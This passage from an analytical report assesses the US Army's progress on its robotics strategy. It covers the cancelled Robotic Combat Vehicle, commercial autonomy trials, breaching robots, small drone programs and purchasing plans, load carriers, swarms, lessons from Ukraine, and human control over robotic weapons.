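Meanwhile, the program became a formal competition. In September 2023, McQ, Textron, General Dynamics Land Systems and Oshkosh Defense received a combined $24.72 million to build two prototypes each by August 2024, according to *Army selects four companies for Robotic Combat Vehicle prototypes* (John, 2023). The product manager called this the "official transition for us out of experimentation". The Army planned for one winner to build up to nine complete prototypes in fiscal year 2026. It would then decide on production in 2027 and equip the first unit in 2028, which would have been at least two years before the strategy's deadline.

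The Army was buying the robots' chassis, weapons, radios and software separately, and companies complained to reporters that nobody had explained who would fit them together. They also thought the Army was too attached to its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Officials conceded that the software wasn't ready and that soldiers could use the early robots only for limited missions, but said that trying the robots in the field was the only way to improve them. They also said that buying the parts separately kept the Army from being stuck with one bad system.

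### Why the Army cancelled it

Textron's Ripsaw M3 won the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) competition in early March 2025, according to unnamed sources in Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron's Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say*. The Army never signed the contract. Around the time of the selection, its leaders listed the RCV for cuts in a budget exercise meant to move 8 percent of spending to higher priorities.

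On 1 May the Army's secretary, Dan Driscoll, and its chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, announced the Army Transformation Initiative, a broad reorganization. In their *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025), they ordered a merger of TRADOC, which had published the robotics strategy, with Army Futures Command. They also promised to cancel programs that were "dated, late-to-need, overpriced, or difficult-to-maintain". The letter doesn't mention the RCV, but the general in charge of ground combat vehicles emailed his staff the same day that the RCV's development would stop. Breaking Defense made the email public in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*. The Army was also cutting crewed vehicles, including the M10 Booker light tank.

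Driscoll objected to the vehicle's size, weight, cost and vulnerability to drones. An Army official told Breaking Defense that the service still needed robotic combat vehicles but didn't want to depend on one company and "pay almost $3 million per copy". The price was a serious problem because the Army had originally described the Light as expendable, and few commanders would treat a $3 million vehicle that way, especially if a far cheaper drone could destroy it.

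Sen. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told Driscoll to review the decision. She called it "terribly unfair and a real mistake" and saw the RCV as the kind of innovation the battlefield required, according to Defense Daily's *Collins Slams Army's Decision To Cancel Robotic Combat Vehicle*. Collins had a local interest, since Howe & Howe, the Textron subsidiary that developed the Ripsaw, is a Maine company. Her complaint about fairness still has some merit, because the Army changed its mind about price after the companies had built their prototypes and apparently after it had picked a winner. But fairness to the bidders is a weak reason to buy a vehicle that the Army no longer thinks is worth the cost.

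The Army had also departed from the order in the wingman plan by seeking a purpose-built RCV a decade early, while the software was still unreliable. It therefore had to justify an expensive vehicle that soldiers could so far use only for limited missions.

The Congressional Research Service interpreted the decision as a move to a cheaper approach rather than an end to robotic combat vehicles. Later events support that interpretation, so the strategy's 2030 goal remains even though the program has ended.

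### Cheaper vehicles and commercial software

In August 2025 the Army awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to install their driving software on infantry vehicles, which soldiers would evaluate in May 2026. The Army said the trials would test how reliable commercial autonomy was and whether it had "real operational value".

Within a month, the Army dropped the Infantry Squad Vehicle, a light truck that carries a squad, from the plan and told each company to bring a vehicle of its choice. In Breaking Defense's *Army shaking up new autonomy initiative, pivoting away from ISVs*, an industry official blamed "underlying deficiencies" that made the truck a poor candidate for driverless use, along with possible safety risks and the small size of the contracts. The Army said it would now judge the software directly on how well it carried out missions. It does not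 appear to have published results from the May 2026 trials, so it is hard to tell whether commercial software has overcome the weaknesses the Army found in 2024.

The Army also started over on the vehicle itself, asking companies in August 2025 about a commercial robotic vehicle costing no more than $650,000, a little over a fifth of the RCV's reported price.

Companies brought many candidates to the Association of the US Army's annual show in October 2026. Cazalet (2026), in *AUSA 2026*, reports that most were "skateboards", four-wheeled vehicles with a flat deck that can carry different equipment. Cazalet suggests that the Army moved from tracks to wheels partly because wheeled vehicles are usually cheaper to buy and maintain. Ceder (2026), in *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*, reports that in another partnership at the show, Forterra put its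 driving software on Hypercraft's Razorback.

AM General's entry uses a Humvee chassis, much like the first stage of the 2017 wingman plan. The company has shown it with a cargo crane, a drone launcher, and a 30 mm cannon and missiles for shooting down drones. The version with the cannon and missiles would count as an unmanned combat vehicle if the Army bought it. For now, the weapons are mostly a sales proposal, and the Army is trying out such vehicles mainly as supply carriers under Project SUSTAINMENT.

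### Breaching minefields

Engineers breach an obstacle by opening a lane through mines, wire or ditches so that other units can pass, often under enemy fire. The work suits a robot because it is extremely dangerous, the distance is short, and the machine attacks an obstacle, so it doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians.

DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes a breaching demonstration at Fort Hood in October 2025, in which the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used the large RACER vehicle. The vehicle is a version of Textron's M5, according to Janes. Textron had also entered the M5 for the Medium RCV, the abandoned branch of the combat vehicle program.

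The Army then began a program called the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability. It chose Caterpillar, Forterra, IDV USA and Overland AI as contractors in July 2026, according to *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026). Their proposals range from self-driving commercial machinery to purpose-built robots with interchangeable breaching equipment. Soldiers must be able to control the machines from beyond their line of sight. An Army unit will assess the prototypes in early 2027, and the Army will use the unit's feedback to decide on production.

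Soldiers tried related equipment at Fort Bragg in August 2026. The U.S. Army concluded in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* that cheap, replaceable robots could reduce the risk to soldiers and clear obstacles faster. Companies took part alongside the soldiers, so the 2027 assessment should be a better guide to how ordinary engineers would manage. A positive result could let the Army decide on production well before 2030, but breaching machines would improve on the route clearance promised for 2020 only after a long delay.

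### No combat vehicle in ordinary units yet

As of early December 2026, the Army does not appear to have fielded any unmanned combat vehicle, even a teleoperated one. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, a trade report from November 2026, still counted the RCV among several failed or altered attempts to field larger ground robots. The Army has instead given working units small numbers of unmanned vehicles for trials. For example, Overland AI has a $2 million contract to supply autonomous vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division for evaluation and use, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles*.

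The Marine Corps has moved further towards regular purchases. In June 2026 it pursued a $20 million production contract for fully autonomous ground vehicles. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) described the contract as the first of its kind.

Harper (2026), in *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*, explained that all the services have found ground robots harder to field than air or sea drones, partly because of rough terrain and varied obstacles. The Defense Department planned a demonstration in North Dakota for October 2026 to find vehicles to add to an online marketplace for the services. Its list of core missions included reconnaissance, supply, bomb disposal, route clearance, guarding a perimeter and evacuating the wounded. The list did not include attacking the enemy, although a catch-all category could cover it.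 Russia and Ukraine were already using ground robots for a variety of missions in their war, so a lack of uses does not explain the American services' slow progress.

The Army has four years left to meet the mid-term goal. The goal is worded modestly enough that a remotely driven vehicle would meet it. A cheap wheeled robot with a weapon on its deck could qualify if the Army issues it for regular use.

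### Human control of weapons

The wingman plan was stricter about weapons than the strategy was. Under the plan, a person would operate them remotely until 2045, even after the vehicle could drive itself anywhere.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. Most of them need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The directive's rule on human judgment doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so whether the Army keeps Sadowski's 2017 promise to Kimmons of human control over lethal decisions depends on how it designs and uses each machine.

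In recent tests, people have still decided whether to fire. On 15 October 2026, DARPA sent four self-driving vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in an experiment that the US European Command had requested. According to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, an operator received a satellite image of a simulated threat and sent the robots to investigate. The leading vehicle identified a possible target by itself, stopped and waited for instructions. Two others moved up to cover it, and a person then fired a simulated rocket that hit a target about 300 yards away. The operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

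The robots at Fort Knox searched for the enemy and selected what to report, so the operator's judgment depended partly on their selections. Operator control also depends on the radio link, as the strategy's far-term plans did. If the enemy jams the link, a robot that requires permission to fire can't do so, and the Army must either accept that limit or give the robot more autonomy. DARPA planned another test for December 2026 to find out what soldiers thought of the system.

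## Drones, load carriers and exoskeletons for small units

Under the strategy, the Army planned to equip soldiers on foot first, with portable drones, load carriers and better bomb-disposal robots by the end of 2020. For the 2020s it also wanted exoskeletons, reconnaissance swarms, and a tactical drone that could operate without a runway. By 2040 swarms would watch an area continuously, and soldiers would wear what the U.S. Army draft calls a "warrior suit", an exoskeleton with a display that shows a shared picture of the battle and connects the wearer to weapons. The suit remained in the final text, according to Kimmons.

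### Drones from squad to battalion

Squads of about nine soldiers make up platoons, which make up companies, which in turn make up battalions. In March 2017, Dvorak's slides listed a small drone for each level. Companies and battalions had the Raven and the Puma, light airplanes that could fly for 90 minutes or more and reach about 6 miles. Squads would get the Soldier Borne Sensor, which would weigh about three ounces and fly for 20 minutes. Platoons could use the Raven, but an airplane can't hover outside a window or perch on a roof to keep watch. The 3-pound drone listed for platoons could do both, but the Army had not funded it.

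By May 2026 the Army had chosen drones for every level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems Programs* (2026). Some of these choices are recent contracts, so the drones in the last column may not have reached every unit.

| Unit | March 2017 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Squad | Soldier Borne Sensor, planned | Black Hornet |
| Platoon | Raven; hovering drone unfunded | Skydio X10D and Teal Black Widow for reconnaissance; small drones that can carry weapons |
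| Company | Raven and Puma | Models from Anduril, Performance Drone Works and AeroVironment |
| Battalion | Puma | AeroVironment P550 |

The Army fielded its squad drone by the 2020 deadline. After soldiers had tried three products, it ordered 60 sets of the Black Hornet, a tiny helicopter, for $2.6 million in May 2018, according to the U.S. Army's *Army to purchase additional Soldier Borne Sensor Systems*. Vergun (2018) reported in *Small, birdlike UAS to provide eyes in the sky for Soldiers* that nearly all of the first batch would go to one infantry brigade. The 3rd Brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division received the first sets, each with one aircraft for day and one for night, according to Shephard Media's *US Army deploys first SBS UAS*. The Congressional Research Service dates the first fielding to fiscal year 2019, which meets the deadline even under the stricter test.

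The Army has since spent more than $215 million on that model and agreed to buy up to $91 million worth of its successor, according to Shephard Media's *Teledyne FLIR Defense Wins $91 million deal for Black Hornet 4 UAS*. At the first order's price of about $43,000 a set, $215 million would buy roughly 5,000 sets. The Army probably bought fewer, because such orders usually include spare parts and training.

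The platoon drone arrived late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2024), the Army chose a Skydio quadcopter in February 2022 and issued the first ones that September, almost two years after the strategy's near term ended. Ryan (2025) reported in *Army begins production of second tranche of short-range reconnaissance UAS* that more than 16 brigades had the drone by August 2025.

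For the second version, the Army picked Teal's Black Widow over a newer Skydio model. Teal's parent company said the program might cover nearly 6,000 systems, according to Defense Daily's *Red Cat Wins Army's Short Range Reconnaissance Small UAS Production Deal*. The Army requested only 270 in its fiscal year 2025 budget, so the company's figure appears to be a maximum rather than an order. In December 2025 the Army also ordered the Skydio model, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025).

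The Army was soon looking for the next version of its short-range reconnaissance drone. In *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off*, Winkler (2026) reported that the Army invited the makers of more than a dozen drones to Alabama in June 2026 and chose five companies for a manufacturing readiness check. The Raven served for about 20 years, but the Army now seems to expect a platoon's drone to last only a few years before something better replaces it.

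Larger units still lack a tactical drone that can operate without a runway. The Army's program for one, the Future Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System, had reached flight demonstrations when the Army cancelled it in 2025 along with the Robotic Combat Vehicle. Two senior officials confirmed the decision in Defense Daily's *Army Ends ITEP, FTUAS, RCV Development, HAC-D Seeks Details On Planned Cuts*. The battalion drone meets part of this need. The Army asked for an aircraft weighing less than 55 pounds, with a range of 25 to 37 miles and an endurance of 5 to 10 hours, and was interested in vertical takeoff. It is also adding heavier drones to its online marketplace for units. The Army could therefore still meet the strategy's goal by the end of 2030, even without the program intended for it.

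### The plan to buy a million drones

In November 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that the Army expected to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. It was then buying about 50,000 a year, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army is going to buy a million drones*. In February 2026 Driscoll gave the aim as up to a million within two years, according to Troutman (2026), in *Army secretary calls for rapid drone scaling at inaugural warfighter competition*. This shortened the timeline but no longer set a minimum.

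Spending figures for 2026 are easier to find than drone counts. *On the Posture of the United States Army* (Driscoll and LaNeve, 2026), presented to the Senate in May, describes the Army's equipment plans but does not give the number of drones bought or in stock. The Army's drone marketplace, which opened in March and lets units order approved models directly, has passed $750 million in sales, according to the U.S. Army's *Drone Marketplace goes live, expands functionality*. The Army received $512.8 million for its family of small drones in fiscal year 2026, and the Pentagon reported allocating another $300 million from a 2025 spending law. The request for 2027 is $349.6 million, according to the Congressional Research Service.

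These sums are hard to reconcile with buying a million drones. The whole 2027 request would provide about $350 per drone, while the Army expected to pay $65,000 for a second-version platoon system with two aircraft. Most of the drones would have to be very simple, or the Army would need other funding. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for a central group working on autonomous warfare, but its budget documents don't specify how much, if any, would pay for the Army's small drones.

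The Army's request also includes $151 million for Sky Foundry, a program to make drones and parts in government depots and arsenals. Its reported goal is to make 10,000 drones within a year of getting the money. Driscoll told Reuters that he also wanted a supply chain able to make as many drones as the Army needed in a war. This may be more sensible than building a large stockpile, because new jammers could make many of the drones useless before anyone used them.

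### Load carriers and the city scene of 2025

The load carrier in the strategy's city scene exists, although the Army has changed its name from the Squad Multipurpose Equipment Transport to the Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport (S-MET). *Army Announces Small Multipurpose Equipment Transport Inc. II Contract Awards* (Tricomo, 2024) describes the first version as an eight-wheeled vehicle that carries 1,000 pounds and generates electricity. That capacity is about 110 pounds for each member of a nine-soldier squad. The vehicle reduces the squad's physical load, but one soldier has to give some attention to driving it by radio control.

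In 2019, Hatfield listed a trial of 80 S-METs with two infantry brigades. By September 2024, the vehicle's main users were infantry brigades, bomb-disposal units and the brigades that advise foreign armies. Tricomo gives no total for the first version, and the figure of 80 covers only the trial, not the vehicles the Army later issued.

The second version should carry twice as much as the first. Soldiers who had used the first one also wanted the new one to be quieter and more reliable, and to supply more power for drones and radios. In September 2024 American Rheinmetall and HDT received a combined $22 million to build eight prototypes each. At that point the Army planned to sign a production contract in late fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and to buy up to 2,195 vehicles.

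The city scene came closer to reality than the convoy scene. By 2025 the Army had issued the pocket drone, the platoon drone and the S-MET to ordinary units for regular use, but only in some brigades. It's unclear from the published figures how many squads had all three. In the scene, drones and ground robots also work together to give leaders a fuller picture, which requires more than having both kinds of machine.

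The Army now wants carriers that drive themselves. In August 2026 it chose six companies for a project called Infantry Last Tactical Mile: American Rheinmetall, Forterra, HDT, Hendrick's Motorsports, Maren-Go and Overland AI. Their machines must work beyond the operator's line of sight, according to *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026). They are supposed to bring supplies to the front line, carry back the wounded and extend the radio network. Carrying back the wounded is another of the draft's aims for the 2020s. An Army unit will assess the machines in early 2027, before the Army decides on production.

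Rheinmetall and HDT are building machines for both projects, and the two production decisions could come within months of each other. If a self-driving carrier does well, the Army may have less reason to buy 2,195 S-METs. Drones could also make some deliveries. The Army signed a contract for initial cargo drones in 2025, although the requirement to carry 125 pounds over 8 miles is far below the load and range in the strategy's draft.

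### Bomb-disposal robots and exoskeletons

The draft's promise on bomb disposal was only that the Army would continue to invest. Dvorak (2018), in *Army Unmanned Systems Roadmap Through 2035 (DRAFT)*, lists the main programs and how far each had got through the Army's approval process by April 2018:

| Program | Status of the requirement |
|---|---|
| Man Transportable Robot System, Increment 2 | Approved for production |
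| Common Robotic System, Individual | Approved for development in 2016; production document in draft |
| Common Robotic System, Heavy | Waiting for a review by senior generals |
| Common Robotic System, Vehicle | None yet |

These programs would replace the assortment of robots that the Army had bought during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Hatfield counted 12 actively managed programs across the Army's whole robotics portfolio in 2018 and 15 a year later, while the number of "emerging" programs fell from 12 to 6. The Army had therefore met the goal, as the draft worded it, before 2020. Whether it passed the stricter test depends on how many of the new robots bomb-disposal units had by the end of 2020. The slides from 2018 and 2019 don't show this, because they list programs and approvals rather than deliveries.

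Exoskeletons were at an earlier stage. Dvorak expected a formal requirement for them in 2019 and listed none for the warrior suit. In the draft, an exoskeleton would let a soldier wear more armor and carry heavier weapons in close combat. The frame itself has weight, and a powered one needs batteries, so it helps only if it saves the wearer more effort than it adds. The S-MET avoids this problem by taking the load off the soldier, but it is of little use on stairs, where extra armor might be most valuable in a city fight.

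The Army has until the end of 2030 to issue exoskeletons. The weaker wording of the goal requires only investment, so the Army could meet it without giving any soldier an exoskeleton.

### Swarms and common control

The word "swarm" is used loosely, but in a true swarm the machines divide the work among themselves. If the enemy shoots one down, the others spread out to cover its area without waiting for an order. The draft described this kind of swarm as large numbers of mostly simple robots that share information and produce a "desired collective behavior". When twenty drones have twenty pilots, each pilot decides where one drone goes, even if the group looks like a swarm from the ground. A single operator can also direct several machines by leaving the steering to software, but the operator still gives each machine its task.

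Individual pilots fly the squad and platoon drones that the Army has fielded. In a DARPA experiment at Fort Knox in October 2026, one operator directed a small team of four ground vehicles. The Army's June 2023 plans included a drone swarm for each company, and the Army was still working out the requirements in November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its May 2026 survey of small-drone programs doesn't list a company swarm. The Army may be developing swarms under other programs, but it does not appear to have fielded a true swarm by late 2026. The goal isn't due until the end of 2030.

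Common control means running many kinds of machine with one software package. Swarms would reduce the need for it because the operator would have fewer machines to manage individually. Until then, it matters a good deal to a squad that has to carry every controller and its batteries. The Army approved a requirement for a universal robotic controller in 2016. According to Ryan, by 2025 its platoon drones worked with shared control software and with the Android map application that soldiers use to follow each other's positions. This is progress for drones, but it does not establish that the same soldier can also run a ground robot from the same controller, as the strategy intended.

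### What the war in Ukraine changed

The strategy most misjudged the timing of cheap machines. The draft put expendable robots in the 2030s, when they would let commanders take risks "previously unimaginable" with crewed units. Cheap attack drones became central to the fighting in Ukraine in the early 2020s. Ukraine and Russia each make about 4 million drones a year, according to a Reuters report in The Independent.

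One-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode, were already available when TRADOC wrote the strategy. The Army had bought small numbers of them for special forces in the mid-2010s. The draft also predicted that drones would carry small guided weapons in the 2020s. But it described small drones mainly as a way to see the enemy, and did not predict how cheap they would become or how many an army would use up. Driscoll now wants the Army to treat drones as expendable ammunition, according to The Jerusalem Post.

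The Army is buying sets of six small drones for platoons. Soldiers fly them through a camera view and can arm them. Congress also provided $141.1 million in fiscal year 2026 for one-way attack drones with a range of up to 12 miles. Udinmwen (2026), in *3D-printed bomb could give US Army squads precision strikes beyond 3 miles*, reported that the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany built, armed and flew its own attack drone, apparently the first time an Army unit had done so without help from contractors. In April 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to have unmanned systems in every division by the end of 2026. An earlier Pentagon effort, Replicator, was supposed to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025, but the Pentagon had given no update on it by that November.

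It is less clear how closely the Army should follow Ukraine's example. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that some analysts doubt camera-guided attack drones have been as effective there as their reputation suggests. The front has also moved slowly, which suits short-range drones and the workshops that supply them. An American brigade that advances quickly would have to bring its drones, batteries and repair shops along.

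The Army would also need trained people. RAND found in 2025 that it couldn't train enough drone operators. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reported that about 30 soldiers were training as drone specialists at a base in Arizona by August 2026. The Army wants a million drones, so 30 specialists is a small start, although most drone pilots will presumably be ordinary soldiers with other jobs.

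The strategy correctly warned that adversaries would use more robots and would jam, deceive and hack communications and satellite navigation. But it did not list defense against enemy drones among its priorities for any period. The Army now wants $994 million for such defenses in fiscal year 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Here's how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion in procuring*. This is almost twice what it requested for its own small drones and one-way attack drones together. The Army's combat training centers have also added enemy drones and electronic warfare to their exercises.

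The draft called for backup communications and machines that could work without satellite navigation. The requirements document that the Army approved in December 2018 was more specific. According to Hatfield, a machine should make itself inert, return to base or allow soldiers to recover it safely if its operator loses control of it.
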